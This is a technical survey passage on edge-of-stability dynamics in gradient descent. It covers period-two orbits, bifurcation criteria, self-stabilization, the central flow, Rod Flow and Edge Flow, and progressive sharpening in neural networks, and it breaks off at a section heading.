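Here D³L[v, v, vᵢ], the third derivative taken twice along v and once along vᵢ, measures how fast the curvature along v changes as the weights move along vᵢ. The right side is the fourth derivative along v. Just past the threshold, gradient descent has a small stable period-two orbit if and only if the inequality holds. If the inequality fails, the weights leave the neighborhood of the minimum at any learning rate above the threshold.

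Every term in the sum is positive or zero, so other directions can only help to stabilize the oscillation. Mulayoff and Stich illustrate this with

L(x₁, x₂) = ½x₁² + ⅒x₂² + βx₁²x₂ + ⅒x₁⁴

The minimum is at the origin, with curvature 1 along x₁ and 0.2 along x₂. Along x₁ alone the loss is ½x₁² + ⅒x₁⁴, which steepens away from the minimum as L₊ does, so the guessed condition fails for every β. The exact criterion becomes 60β² > 2.4, or |β| > 0.2. In numerical runs, gradient descent settled into a period-two orbit when |β| was above 0.2 and diverged when it was below.

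The orbit shows how the second weight helps. If x₁ alternates between a and −a, then x₁² stays equal to a², and x₂ settles at −5βa², where its gradient is zero. This shift in x₂ lowers the curvature along x₁. The x₁ gradient becomes x₁(1 + (0.4 − 10β²)a²), so the valley is effectively flatter for larger swings when 10β² > 0.4, which again means |β| > 0.2. With β = 0.5 and η = 2.1, x₁ alternates between ±0.151 while x₂ stays at −0.057.

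Litman (2026), in *The Origin of Edge of Stability*, reaches the same inequality by another route. For two points x and y, take the quantity

L(x) + L(y) − ‖x − y‖²/(2η)

Its critical points are exactly the fixed points of gradient descent, where x = y, and the period-two orbits, where x ≠ y. Near an isolated minimum, each small orbit has a center and a half-amplitude a, and the center depends on a. Eliminating the center leaves a function of a alone:

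½ aᵀ(H − (2/η)I)a + ¼Q(a)

plus a constant and smaller terms, where H is the Hessian at the minimum and I is the identity matrix. Q combines the fourth derivative with the effect of the shifting center, and it is negative along v exactly when Mulayoff and Stich's inequality holds. Along a unit vector u in the sharpest direction, the squared half-amplitude is approximately

(2/η − 2/η꜀) / Q(u)

where η꜀ is the learning rate at the threshold. For L₋, Q is −1 and η꜀ is 2, which gives (η − 2)/η, the exact value found above. For L₊, Q is 1, so the orbit lies below the threshold.

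Litman's analysis also covers minima at which several directions share the largest curvature, while Mulayoff and Stich require a single sharpest direction. However, Litman identifies where orbits exist but not which of them attract the weights.

### Losses that flatten everywhere

These results hold only close to the minimum and just past the threshold, but assumptions about the whole loss can remove both limits. In *Beyond the Quadratic Approximation*, Ma, Kunin and colleagues (2022) studied symmetric, convex losses of a single weight, with curvature that is highest at the minimum and decreases steadily towards zero on both sides. They call this subquadratic growth and proposed it after plotting the losses of image classifiers along the gradient direction.

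For every learning rate above 2/L″(0), gradient descent provably converges to a period-two orbit ±x_η from almost every starting point. The orbit satisfies ηL′(x_η) = 2x_η, so each step moves the iterate to its mirror image. The orbit's amplitude increases with η, and no learning rate causes divergence or chaos.

One example from Ma and colleagues has L′(x) = ln(1 + x) for positive x, with L symmetric about zero. The threshold is again η = 2. The orbit condition gives an amplitude of about 4.05 at η = 5 and 1.14 at η = 3. They started a run at x = −5 with η = 5, then lowered η to 3 at step 100 and to 1 at step 150. The loss dropped after each reduction, and after the second the run converged to the minimum. The fourth-derivative test does not apply to this loss because its curvature, 1/(1 + |x|), has a kink at the minimum. Near the threshold, the orbit's amplitude grows in proportion to η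 − 2 rather than its square root, so the square-root law depends on smoothness.

Ma and colleagues also give a model in which training data cause the flattening. The model is a small ReLU network with one shared weight w, and the correct output is zero for every input. An input of size x contributes x²w² to the loss while |w| is below 1/x and a constant 1 beyond that. With two inputs of sizes 1 and 10, the average loss has curvature 101 while |w| is below 0.1. Between 0.1 and 1, only the smaller input contributes curvature, and the total is 1. With inputs spread over many sizes, the curvature falls more gradually.

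With more weights, the theorem extends to losses that are sums of such functions along perpendicular directions. Each direction then oscillates independently, and the phases can combine in many ways, giving many period-two orbits. Chen and Bruna object that this separation fails even in matrix factorization, where the model multiplies two weight matrices to match a target. In their experiments, instability in the second direction made the whole run diverge instead of adding the independent oscillation that the separable model predicts. For non-convex subquadratic losses, Ma and colleagues prove only that gradient descent stays within a bounded region, and some of their simulations with these losses are chaotic. Mulayoff and Stich add that the subquadratic assumption rules out subcritical flips and does not cover many practical problems, including regression with squared error.

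### Products of weights

A neural network multiplies weights from successive layers, and the simplest loss with this feature is ½(xy − μ)², with two weights and a positive target μ. Its minima form the curve xy = μ. Chen and Bruna calculate that the sharpness at a minimum is (x − y)² + 2μ, so the flattest minimum has x = y and sharpness 2μ. When η > 1/μ, every minimum is unstable. For η between 1/μ and 1.5/μ, they prove that x − y shrinks to zero, provided that both weights stay positive. Each weight then follows the update for the double well ¼(x² − μ)².

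For the double well with μ = 1, Hofmann gives the period-two orbit in closed form:

x± = ½(√(1 + 3/η) ± √(1 − 1/η))

The period-2 orbit appears at η = 1. At η = 1.1 its two points are 1.116 and 0.815, where the curvature is 2.74 and 0.99 respectively, so the sharpness alternates between values above and below the threshold 2/η = 1.82. The orbit's multiplier over a full cycle is 9 − 2(1 + η)², which is 0.18 at η = 1.1, so the orbit is strongly attracting.

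Chen and Bruna proved that gradient descent on the double well converges to this orbit from almost every starting point between 0 and √μ, for η between 1/μ and 1.121/μ. They extended the result to a small network with one ReLU neuron and one output weight, learning to copy a teacher neuron. The neuron turns towards the teacher's direction, and the sizes of the weights in the network's two layers become equal and then alternate between two values.

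In these cases the loss never reaches zero. At η = 1.1, the double well's loss alternates between about 0.015 and 0.028 for as long as training continues. Real networks keep improving at the edge of stability, and product models can too if the learning rate is low enough for some minima to be stable. The weights can then oscillate across the curve of minima while drifting along it towards flatter points.

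In 2023, Zhu and colleagues proved that gradient descent on (x²y² − 1)² converges with a final sharpness just below 2/η. This loss corresponds to a four-layer linear network in which two weights start at x and two at y. They chose it because training on (xy − 1)² ends at a sharpness well below 2/η, unlike in real networks.

In the same year, Song and Yun studied losses of the form l(xy), where l is convex, symmetric and subquadratic. They proved that runs from different starting points move onto the same bifurcation diagram, a plot of the period-two points against the learning rate, and then follow it.

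Gan (2026), in *Product-Stability*, replaces these special assumptions with a condition on l at its minimum z*. The condition is that α = 3(l‴)² − l″l⁗ is positive, which is the one-weight criterion for a supercritical flip. The proof works with the output z = xy and the quantity s = x² + y². At a minimum, the sharpness is l″(z*)s. One step of gradient descent gives

z → z − ηs·l′(z) + η²z·l′(z)²

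The last term is small when η is small, so z follows gradient descent on l with an effective learning rate of ηs. A start near a minimum with sharpness slightly above 2/η puts this effective rate just past the threshold, and training then goes through three phases:

- The output z quickly approaches the period-two orbit for its effective learning rate, while s barely changes.
- The slopes l′ at the two points of the orbit have opposite signs, which makes s decrease slowly. The effective learning rate falls, and z follows the two branches of the bifurcation diagram back towards the threshold.
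- Once the sharpness is slightly below 2/η, the oscillation dies out and the weights converge to a minimum.

For small η, the final sharpness is approximately

2/η − 3(l″)⁴η/α

with the derivatives taken at z*. If l is the earlier example L₋, then l″ = 1 and α = 6, so the final sharpness is about 2/η − η/2. At η = 0.1 this is 19.95, against a threshold of 20. The formula requires the starting sharpness to exceed the threshold by some margin. In a run that started too close to it, the weights left the unstable region without first settling onto the diagram, and they ended at a different sharpness.

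The condition holds for two-class cross-entropy, where α equals 2p²(1 − p)²(1 − 3p + 3p²), with p the predicted probability of one class. This is always positive. The result assumes labels that are not fully certain, so that the loss has a minimum at a finite output. For plain squared error α is zero, so the theorem does not apply. It does apply to (zⁿ − a)² with n at least 2, which represents deeper networks, so in these models extra layers turn squared error into a loss with a soft onset. Gan shows that Song and Yun's subquadratic assumption also implies positive α if l is smooth enough.

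### Linear networks

Linear networks multiply matrices without any activation function between the layers. Litman analyzed one with two layers and the loss ½‖W₂W₁ − M‖², where W₁ and W₂ are weight matrices and M is the target matrix. Here the minima again form a manifold, so Litman restricts the calculation to the directions in which the loss changes. Let σ₁ be the largest singular value of M, the greatest factor by which M stretches a vector, and assume that no other singular value equals it. Along the first unstable direction, the reduced function of the half-amplitude t is

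(σ₁ − 1/η)t² − t⁴

plus a constant and smaller terms. It has a critical point at t² = (σ₁ − 1/η)/2, so the period-two orbit appears at η = 1/σ₁ and grows continuously from zero. This is the learning rate at which even the flattest minima, with sharpness 2σ₁, become unstable. In a simulation with 10 inputs, 3 hidden units, 5 outputs and 200 training examples, the measured amplitude followed the predicted square-root growth.

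The result is the same for any hidden layer wide enough to represent M, because extra units only add directions in which the loss is flat. With one weight in each layer and M = 1, Litman's formula matches Hofmann's double-well orbit exactly.

Later singular values of M add further thresholds. Hofmann found that in wide linear networks each singular mode has its own learning-rate threshold, so more modes oscillate at higher learning rates. In 2025, Ghosh and colleagues found the same pattern in deep linear networks, where the oscillation stays within a small subspace whose dimension depends on the learning rate.

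Depth changes the shape of the oscillation too. Hofmann studies a chain of 2n layers with one equal weight x in each, whose output is u = x²ⁿ and whose target is 1. The threshold is at η = 1/n, so deeper chains need smaller steps. With η = c/n and very large n, the output follows

u → u·exp(2cu(1 − u))

This map resembles the Ricker map, a classical model of animal populations. Its derivative at u = 1 is 1 − 2c, which reaches −1 at c = 1, and as c increases further the map goes through a series of period doublings. A positive output cannot diverge under this map, because the exponential brings very large values back towards zero, but chains of finite depth can still diverge.

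### Larger steps

Above the first threshold, a higher learning rate can make the period-two orbit itself unstable. On the double well with minima at ±1, Hofmann shows that this orbit is stable up to η = √5 − 1, about 1.236, where its multiplier reaches −1 and a stable orbit of period four replaces it. Further doublings to periods 8, 16, … accumulate at η ≈ 1.302. The ratio of successive intervals between doublings approaches the Feigenbaum constant, about 4.67, which appears in period-doubling cascades in many unrelated systems. Above η ≈ 1.302 the orbits are mostly chaotic, with occasional ranges of η in which they are periodic.

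At η = 2, the chaos can be described exactly by writing x = √2 cos θ. Each step then triples θ and reverses the sign of x. Differences in θ also triple, so a difference of 10⁻¹⁵ grows to order one in about 32 steps. Above η = 2, orbits escape to infinity.

L₋ has the same cascade as the double well because rescaling turns its update into the double well's, except that the sign flips at each step. The corresponding learning rate for L₋ is larger by exactly 2, and the orbit ±√((η − 2)/η) corresponds to the double well's minimum.

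| Event on the double well | η, double well | η, L₋ |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum loses stability, period-two orbit appears | 1 | 3 |
| Period-two orbit gives way to period four | 1.236 | 3.236 |
| Doublings accumulate | 1.302 | 3.302 |
| Orbits begin to cross between the two wells | 1.598 | 3.598 |
| Bounded motion ends | 2 | 4 |

On L₋, the first event in the table differs slightly. At η = 3 the symmetric orbit loses stability without doubling its period, and two asymmetric period-two orbits, mirror images of each other, replace it. Period four appears only at about η = 3.236. The last row agrees with Mulayoff and Stich's simulations, in which gradient descent on L₋ diverged once η exceeded 4.

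The cascade also appears with many weights. Chen and Bruna used gradient descent to factorize a symmetric matrix, measuring the learning rate η in units of 1/σ₁, where σ₁ is the matrix's largest eigenvalue. The runs reached a period-two orbit for η between 1 and 1.23, a period-four orbit between 1.23 and 1.28, and mostly chaotic motion above that. These values are close to the double well's, as expected if the two factors become balanced along the leading direction. This happened in the runs with η up to 1.38. These results are experimental, and Chen and Bruna explain which steps a proof still lacks.

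Kalra and colleagues (ICLR 2025) described a two-layer linear network, trained on a single example, that reproduces both progressive sharpening and the edge of stability. At higher learning rates, its oscillation goes through period doublings to chaos. Kong and Tao (2020) studied losses with a smooth overall shape and fine ripples. When the steps are too large to follow the ripples but small enough to follow the overall shape, gradient descent can become chaotic without random sampling. The weights then spread over a probability distribution instead of converging to a minimum.

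Chaos can also affect where gradient descent converges. In 2025, Liang and Montúfar studied the product loss (xy − a)² and its extensions to matrices. Gradient descent can converge at learning rates up to 4/λ, twice the usual threshold, but close to that limit the minimum it reaches depends very sensitively on the starting point. With a regularization term, which penalizes large weights, the boundary between starting points that converge and those that diverge becomes a fractal, so a slight change in the starting weights can decide whether training converges.

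### What the small models leave out

Most of these models have no progressive sharpening. The one-weight analyses fix the curvature at the minimum and raise the learning rate, and Gan's theorem starts with the sharpness already slightly above 2/η. Kalra and colleagues' model does have progressive sharpening. Real networks often reach the threshold far from any minimum, where the expansions around a minimum may not apply.

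The criterion for a supercritical flip is also local. It guarantees a stable orbit for learning rates slightly above the threshold and weights sufficiently close to the minimum, but the derivatives at the minimum do not determine how close the weights must be. Ma and colleagues avoid this limitation only by making an assumption about the whole loss.

Mulayoff and Stich's criterion requires an isolated minimum with positive curvature in every direction. Networks with more weights than data usually have manifolds of minima, and the curvature along them is zero, so the formula divides by zero. Adding a penalty on large weights often makes the minima isolated. In the product models, the weights can drift along the curve of minima, and Gan's later preprint extends the analysis to general manifolds. Gan's theorem assumes a single sharpest direction, but Cohen and colleagues saw several Hessian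 eigenvalues reach the threshold together.

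## Theories of why sharpness stays at the threshold

A network that reaches the edge of stability is usually still far from a minimum. The gradient keeps pushing the weights towards sharper regions, but the sharpness stays near 2/η. Theories meant for full networks therefore expand the loss around a moving point on the training path instead of a fixed minimum. Most rely on the same feedback mechanism, which involves the third derivatives of the loss but not the fourth.

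### Self-stabilization

Damian, Nichani and Lee (2023), in *Self-Stabilization*, worked out how an oscillation along the sharpest direction changes the gradient. Let v be the top eigenvector of the Hessian at a point w̄, and suppose the weights are at w̄ + xv. If the expansion of the loss includes third derivatives, the gradient there is

∇L(w̄ + xv) ≈ ∇L(w̄) + λxv + ½x²∇λ

The first term is the gradient without any oscillation. The second pushes the weights back across the valley, too far when λ exceeds 2/η. The third contains ∇λ, the gradient of the sharpness, which points in the direction where the sharpness rises fastest. ∇λ appears because the sharpness is the curvature along v, so its gradient is a third derivative of the loss.

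The second term changes sign whenever x does, so it nearly cancels over two steps. The third term depends on x², so it acts in the same direction on both sides of the valley. Gradient descent subtracts the gradient, so this term moves the weights by −½ηx²∇λ at each step and lowers the sharpness. The catapult in the two-weight example works the same way.

Two numbers are enough to follow the feedback. Let x be the displacement along v, and let y be the excess of the sharpness over 2/η. The constant α = −∇L·∇λ is the rate at which the sharpness would rise if the weights simply followed the gradient, and β = ‖∇λ‖² measures how strongly an oscillation lowers it. One step of gradient descent is then approximately

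x → −(1 + ηy)x

y → y + η(α − βx²/2)

The first line applies the multiplier 1 − ηλ with λ = 2/η + y. The second adds the two changes in sharpness, ηα from the ordinary gradient and −½ηβx² from the oscillation. This simple form assumes that ∇λ is perpendicular to v and that the loss has no curvature in the directions of ∇L and ∇λ.

While x is small, the sharpness rises at a steady rate. Once it passes 2/η, y is positive and x grows at every step. When x² exceeds 2α/β, the oscillation lowers the sharpness faster than the gradient raises it, and y eventually turns negative. Then x shrinks, and the sharpness begins to rise again. The two effects balance at y = 0 and x² = 2α/β.

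### A worked cycle

With the invented values η = 0.01, α = 50 and β = 10⁴, the threshold 2/η is 200, and the sharpness would rise by 0.5 per step without an oscillation. The oscillation cancels this rise when x² = 0.01, so the weights alternate between x = 0.1 and x = −0.1 while the sharpness stays at 200.

To see how the system behaves near this balance, write |x| = 0.1 + s and keep only the terms that are linear in s and y:

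s → s + 0.001y

y → y − 10s

The multipliers of this linear map are 1 ± 0.1i. Because they are complex, s and y rotate around the balance by about 0.0997 radians per step, so a full cycle takes about 63 steps. In general the multipliers are 1 ± iη√(2α), so cycles are shorter when sharpness rises faster.

The cycle does not damp at this order. The multipliers have size √1.01, or about 1.005, so the swings in fact grow by about 0.5% per step, or 37% per cycle. This growth is of order η²α per step, which is as small as the effects the approximation leaves out, so the map does not determine whether a real network's cycles grow or shrink. In the continuous-time version, where a step takes time η and η is very small, the growth disappears and every cycle repeats exactly. Damian and colleagues show that this version is a disguised form of the Lotka–Volterra model of predators and prey, and that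 it conserves the quantity

z − ln z − 1 + y²/α

where z is the ratio of x² to its balance value 2α/β.

This quantity gives the size of large cycles. If the sharpness crosses 200 while x is only 0.001, then in continuous time it swings between about 180 and 220, and |x| peaks at about 0.34. The sharpness rises by at most 0.5 per step but falls by more than 5 per step at the peak of the oscillation, which explains the sawtooth shape of measured sharpness curves. The oscillation also adds about x²/η to the loss. At the peak, this added loss is nearly twelve times its value at the balance, so each cycle produces a spike in the loss.

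In Damian and colleagues' experiments on real networks, the cycles did damp, and after a few of them x and y settled at the balance. Their more general equations include a possible cause. If the loss has curvature μ in the direction of ∇λ, each step undoes a fraction ημ of the earlier movement in that direction. If y is therefore also multiplied by 1 − ημ at each step, then with the invented values the cycles damp whenever μ is above 1, which is small compared with a sharpness of 200.

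The balance in this cycle is a period-two orbit that can lose stability with nearby trajectories spiraling away from it. Its multipliers over two steps are (1 ± 0.1i)², or 0.99 ± 0.2i. In the damped version, this complex pair leaves the unit circle as μ falls through 1, which is the linear condition for a Neimark–Sacker bifurcation.

### Training under a limit on curvature

At the balance, the oscillation cancels the part of the gradient that would raise the sharpness and leaves the rest almost unchanged. Damian and colleagues conclude that gradient descent at the edge of stability approximately solves the constrained problem of minimizing L(w) subject to λ(w) ≤ 2/η. More precisely, the weights stay close to a path on which each gradient step is followed by a projection back onto the set of stable points, where the sharpness is at most 2/η and the loss has no slope along v.

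The loss falls steadily along the constrained path, because the path is stable and a version of the descent lemma applies to it. The loss of the actual weights is higher by about x²/η. The fluctuations in x² are bounded, so over many steps the decline along the path outweighs them. This explains why the loss rises and falls from step to step but decreases over time.

The theorem behind this picture has several conditions:

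- The sharpness would rise along the constrained path, so α is positive, and ∇L and ∇λ are not close to perpendicular.
- Only one eigenvalue is near the threshold. The second largest must stay below c/η for some c less than 2.
- The fourth derivatives are small enough, compared with the third, for the expansion to hold.
- Certain second and third derivatives in the other directions are much smaller than the worst case allows.
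- The oscillation never becomes much smaller than its balance value.

Under these conditions, the predictions hold for a number of steps proportional to 1/(η√α). A cycle lasts 2π/(η√(2α)) steps, which scales the same way, so the theorem covers a period comparable to one cycle and does not prove that training converges.

The evidence for longer runs is experimental. Damian and colleagues trained a three-layer fully connected network and a three-layer convolutional network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, and a two-layer Transformer on a text classification dataset, all with squared-error loss. Their equations tracked the sharpness, the loss and the distance from the constrained path. Gradient descent stayed close to that path throughout training, while gradient flow moved steadily away. The condition on fourth derivatives failed in some other runs, especially with logistic loss, and those runs needed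 a more complicated version of the equations.

The restriction to one unstable eigenvalue is more serious, since several eigenvalues often reach the threshold together. When k of them do, the weights oscillate in k directions, and these oscillations affect the curvatures through k(k + 1)/2 combinations of third derivatives. The system does not split into k separate cycles, and its motion looks far more chaotic than with one unstable eigenvalue.

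### The central flow

Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, avoid this difficulty by modelling only the average path. They split the weights into a smooth path w and an oscillation xv around it, and average the gradient over many steps. The term λxv averages to zero and the term in x² does not. If a step lasts a time η, this leaves

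dw/dt = −(∇L(w) + ½σ²∇λ(w))

where σ² is the average of x². To find σ², they require that the sharpness stay at 2/η. Only one value achieves this:

σ² = 2α/β

Over any complete cycle of the reduced map, y returns to where it started, so the average of α − βx²/2 must be zero. The average of x² is therefore 2α/β, the same as its value at the balance. In the worked example, the average of x², σ², is 0.01 whether |x| stays at 0.1 or swings between 0.001 and 0.34.

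When several Hessian eigenvalues are at the threshold, a covariance matrix Σ replaces σ². Σ must keep every Hessian eigenvalue from rising above 2/η, and it can include oscillations only along eigenvectors whose eigenvalue equals 2/η. These conditions and the requirement that Σ have no negative eigenvalues determine Σ uniquely. When every Hessian eigenvalue is below the threshold, Σ is zero and the central flow is ordinary gradient flow. An eigenvalue at the threshold can drop below it again if following the gradient would lower it.

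The central flow is equivalent to gradient flow that slides along the boundary of the region λ ≤ 2/η when it would otherwise cross it. With one eigenvalue at the threshold, the loss falls at the rate

dL/dt = −(‖∇L‖² − α²/β)

which is slower than gradient flow by α²/β but never positive. Raising the learning rate thus has two effects: it shrinks the region that the path may enter, and it moves the weights along the path faster per step. The average loss of the actual weights is higher than the loss on the path by (1/η) times the sum of the eigenvalues of Σ.

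The derivation is informal, but tests on real networks support it. Cohen and colleagues trained a convolutional network, a ResNet, a Vision Transformer, an LSTM recurrent network, a Transformer and Mamba, a more recent sequence model, using squared-error and cross-entropy losses. The image models trained on part of CIFAR-10 and the others on an artificial sorting task. Starting from the same weights, the central flow generally stayed close to gradient descent, while gradient flow ended up much further away. In the Vision Transformer run with η = 0.01, the first eigenvalue reached the threshold of 200 at about step 2,900 and the second at about step 3,600. Later, with three eigenvalues at the threshold, Σ correctly predicted the average size of the oscillation along each of the three directions, although the individual oscillations looked erratic.

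The central flow's predictions become less accurate as the learning rate increases. At very large rates, gradient descent sometimes diverges partway through training, which the central flow never does. Components with kinks, such as ReLU, and very large spikes in the gradient also reduce accuracy. The predictions are often less accurate with cross-entropy than with squared error, and Cohen and colleagues have no satisfactory explanation for this. They used small networks because computing the flow requires repeatedly estimating eigenvectors and third derivatives.

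The method also applies to RMSProp, which is Adam without momentum. In the central flow for RMSProp, the changing step sizes and the push towards lower curvature together keep the preconditioned sharpness at its threshold. When Cohen and colleagues removed this push from the equations, the path went into sharper regions, where RMSProp takes smaller steps, and the loss fell more slowly. The limit on curvature therefore speeds up training by allowing RMSProp to take larger steps.

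Self-stabilization explains why the sharpness stops at 2/η. The derivation of the central flow imposes this limit rather than explaining it, and the resulting flow shows how the limit affects the long-term path.

### Rod Flow and Edge Flow

Two models from 2026 replace the imposed limit with equations for the oscillation itself. Regis and Chewi (2026), in *Rod Flow*, treat two consecutive positions of the weights as the ends of a rod. Let m be the midpoint and δ half the difference, so that the weights move from m − δ to m + δ. The next midpoint is exactly

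m − (η/2)(∇L(m + δ) + ∇L(m − δ))

At the edge of stability, δ reverses sign at almost every step, so a smooth path cannot follow it. Rod Flow instead tracks the matrix δδᵀ, which is the same for δ and −δ. Regis and Chewi derive exact updates for the midpoint and for this matrix, then turn both into differential equations. The equation for the midpoint includes a correction for the finite step size.

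Rod Flow evaluates gradients at the ends of the rod, so it includes effects of higher derivatives that the central flow drops. On the one-weight loss L₋ from the exact models, its steady state has a squared half-length of 1 − 2/η, which matches the period-two orbit exactly. The central flow is an approximation to Rod Flow for short rods. In tests on a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a Transformer, both stayed orders of magnitude closer to gradient descent than gradient flow did. Rod Flow was more accurate than the central flow on the convolutional network and less accurate on the other two. However, Regis and Chewi started all the flows only after gradient descent had passed the turbulent onset of the edge of stability, so these tests do not show whether Rod Flow can predict the onset.

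Marion (2026), in *Edge Flow*, argues that Rod Flow's equation for the size of the oscillation does not capture self-stabilization at the onset. Edge Flow uses three variables: a center w, a direction u and a magnitude x. In units where a step lasts a time η, they follow

dw/dt = −½(∇L(w + xu) + ∇L(w − xu))

du/dt = 2(H − (uᵀHu)I)u

dx/dt = (λ − 2/η)x

The second equation turns u towards the top eigenvector of the Hessian H. The third equation is the continuous form of the reduced map's first line, and expanding the first equation gives the map's second line. Edge Flow is thus a version of the reduced map in which α, β and the sharpest direction change as the network trains.

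Because x takes time to grow, the sharpness in Edge Flow overshoots 2/η and then oscillates around it with shrinking swings, as it does under gradient descent. The central flow instead sets the average size of the weight oscillations instantly, which holds the sharpness at the threshold without overshoot.

| Model | What it tracks | What sets the size of the oscillation | Start of the network tests |
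|---|---|---|---|
| Central flow | Average path and covariance of the oscillation | The requirement that no eigenvalue exceed 2/η | Initialization |
| Rod Flow | Midpoint and half-difference of consecutive positions | Gradients at the two ends of the rod | After the onset of the edge of stability |
| Edge Flow | Center, direction and magnitude | Growth at the rate λ − 2/η | Initialization |

Marion tested Edge Flow on four architectures with two losses, using only small subsets of CIFAR-10. On one convolutional network, Marion also compared it with the central flow, and the two flows were closer to each other than either was to gradient descent. Simulating Edge Flow at the coarsest setting takes about three times as much computation as gradient descent, because each step needs two gradients and one multiplication by the Hessian.

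The model requires a minimum value for x, since x would otherwise shrink almost to zero before the sharpness reached the threshold. In a small network with η = 0.02, a larger minimum reduced both the overshoot and the spike in the loss. Dividing each step of the center into smaller ones also suppressed the spikes, but the sharpness still returned to 2/η. Marion concludes that the loss spikes come from taking the center's sharp turn in a single large step and are not essential to self-stabilization. The timing of the oscillations also depends on the minimum and on whether the steps are divided, and it matched gradient descent best with a small minimum and undivided steps.

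### Drift along a manifold of minima

Near the end of training, on a manifold of minima, the gradient is zero, so α is zero and nothing pushes the sharpness up. The reduced map then only lowers the sharpness. The continuous-time version of this map conserves y² + βx²/2, so a run that starts with a tiny oscillation and a sharpness slightly above the threshold ends with the sharpness about as far below it. In the earlier catapult, the sharpness started 5 above the threshold and ended about 7.3 below it, which roughly agrees with this prediction, although β changed during the run.

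Arora, Li and Panigrahi (2022), in *Understanding Gradient Descent on Edge of Stability in Deep Learning*, proved this kind of drift for two modified algorithms. The first divides each gradient by its length, so its effective learning rate grows without limit as the gradient vanishes. The second runs gradient descent on √L, whose curvature generally grows without limit near a minimum of L. Both algorithms therefore become unstable near the manifold however small η is. Arora and colleagues showed that, as η approaches zero, the weights first follow gradient flow to the manifold and then move along it towards lower sharpness while jumping from side to side. Their proof requires occasionally adding a tiny random disturbance to the weights, though their experiments did not need one. The result does not cover ordinary gradient descent on L at a constant learning rate.

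Gan's June 2026 preprint covers that case by separating motion across the manifold from motion along it. Across the manifold, a flip bifurcation occurs in the sharpest direction. If the first Lyapunov coefficient is positive, this motion has a stable period-two orbit just past the threshold. Along the manifold, two steps with an oscillation of size p move the weights by approximately −ηp² times the component of ∇λ along the manifold. Self-stabilization moves the weights by half this amount per step, so the two accounts describe the same force.

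The theorem assumes that the Hessian has a single largest eigenvalue at every point of the manifold and that the curvature is zero only in directions along the manifold. It also requires the loss to have continuous fourth derivatives, which excludes ReLU networks. At the minimum w*, the Lyapunov coefficient must be positive and the sharpness must change to first order along the manifold. Under these conditions, Gan proves that gradient descent with η exactly equal to 2/λ(w*) converges to some point on the manifold if it starts close enough to w*.

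The theorem proves convergence where the descent lemma cannot, but only from a start close enough to the manifold of minima, and it does not determine how close. It also does not cover the long earlier phase, when the loss is still high and α is positive. If a network can classify every example correctly, cross-entropy with one-hot labels has no minimum at finite weights, so no such manifold exists and the theorem does not apply.

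The condition on the coefficient may also be stricter than convergence requires. Mulayoff and Stich's criterion for isolated minima divides squared third derivatives by the curvature in each direction, so directions with little curvature have a large stabilizing effect. Gan's version leaves flat directions out of the coefficient and treats their effect separately as drift. The reduced map has no fourth derivative, yet its drift alone lowers the sharpness until the oscillation dies out. This suggests that drift could stabilize training when oscillations are small, even if the coefficient is negative. If the coefficient is positive, the oscillation can instead stay on the small period-two orbit while the sharpness gradually falls through the threshold, as in the product models.

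### Litman's identity for curvature along the step

Litman takes a different approach that needs no expansion around a path or a minimum. Let d be one step of gradient descent, so that d = −η∇L. The exact change in the loss over the step is

−½‖d‖²(2/η − r)

where r is an average of the curvature in the direction of d, taken along the segment between the two positions with more weight near its start. The loss falls if r is below 2/η and rises if r is above it. Adding up K steps gives

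Σ ‖dₖ‖²(2/η − rₖ) = 2(L(w₀) − L(w_K))

Let E be the sum of the squared step lengths ‖dₖ‖². Dividing by E shows that the average of r, weighted by squared step length, equals 2/η minus 2(L(w₀) − L(w_K))/E. If the loss stays bounded while E grows without limit, this average must approach 2/η. For example, if the loss has fallen by 2 and E has reached 100, the average is 0.04 below 2/η. In Litman's runs of 4,000 steps at four learning rates, the weighted average converged to 2/η.

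The identity holds for any twice-differentiable loss, but the conclusion depends on E growing without limit. On the loss ½x² with η = 0.5, gradient descent from x = 1 halves x at every step. E, the sum of the squared step lengths, reaches only 1/3, and the curvature stays at 1, below the threshold of 4. The identity still holds, because ⅓(4 − 1) = 1 is twice the total fall in the loss. Litman presents the result as an explanation of why training is forced to the threshold from any starting point, but an ever-growing E with a bounded loss already means that the weights keep moving without settling. Whether a network does this depends on its loss surface and does not follow from the identity.

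The average r also describes the curvature along the step, not the sharpness. The sharpness is the largest curvature in any direction at a given point, so it must reach about 2/η somewhere along a step with r near that value. But it could be much higher if the steps pointed mostly in flatter directions. The identity sets no upper limit on the sharpness, whereas self-stabilization does.

### Why the sharpness rises in the first place

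Theories of self-stabilization assume progressive sharpening, meaning that the direction that lowers the loss also raises the sharpness (α > 0). This can happen even in small models, such as one with the product loss ½(xy − μ)². Under gradient flow from two equal, small weights, the weights stay equal, and when both are s the eigenvalues of the Hessian are 3s² − μ and μ − s². As s grows from near zero to √μ, the sharpness first falls from μ to μ/2 and then rises to 2μ, which resembles the initial dip and later rise in real networks. For a chain of D single-weight layers with target 1, the sharpness at the minimum where all weights equal 1 is D, which is consistent with the finding that deeper networks sharpen more.

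These models sharpen because each weight's effect on the output is proportional to the product of the others, so the output becomes more sensitive as the weights grow. But they predict that sharpness grows by only a small factor, whereas the sharpness of one VGG network in the 2021 experiments rose more than 300-fold. They also don't explain why harder tasks and larger datasets produce more sharpening.

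Other work proves sharpening in somewhat richer models. In 2022, Li and colleagues proved it for a two-layer network, using the size of the output layer's weights as a stand-in for the sharpness. That year, Agarwala and colleagues also found it in regression models whose output is a quadratic function of the weights. Damian and colleagues describe such results as partial progress, since each depends on the structure of its model.

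Another explanation involves normalization. If a network's output does not change when its weights are rescaled, halving the weights quadruples the curvature. Weight decay, a standard addition to training, continually shrinks the weights. Arora and colleagues cite a 2020 result by Li and colleagues that networks with normalization and weight decay must reach arbitrarily high sharpness if they train to nearly zero loss. Normalization cannot be the general cause, because sharpness also rises in networks without it, including the tanh network in the 2021 experiments.

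No current theory predicts how far sharpness will rise for a given architecture and dataset. Cohen and colleagues treat the loss as a black box, so their central flow cannot show which layers cause the sharpening. Regis and Chewi still list the cause of sharpening as an open problem, as did Gan in June 2026.

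## Tests of the bifurcation account in trained networks

In the small models, a soft flip bifurcation leaves marks that researchers can look for in a real training run:

- A steady state exists and loses its stability.
- One of its multipliers passes through −1 at that moment.
- The weights then alternate between two positions from step to step.
- The amplitude of the alternation grows from zero as the square root of the distance past the threshold.
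- The first Lyapunov coefficient at the steady state is positive.
- A parameter controls the onset, and moving it back makes the oscillation die out.

A multiplier of −1 and a growing alternation also occur on a quadratic loss, so only a stable alternation, square-root growth and a positive coefficient would distinguish a bifurcation from a plain loss of stability.

### Alternation in a small Transformer

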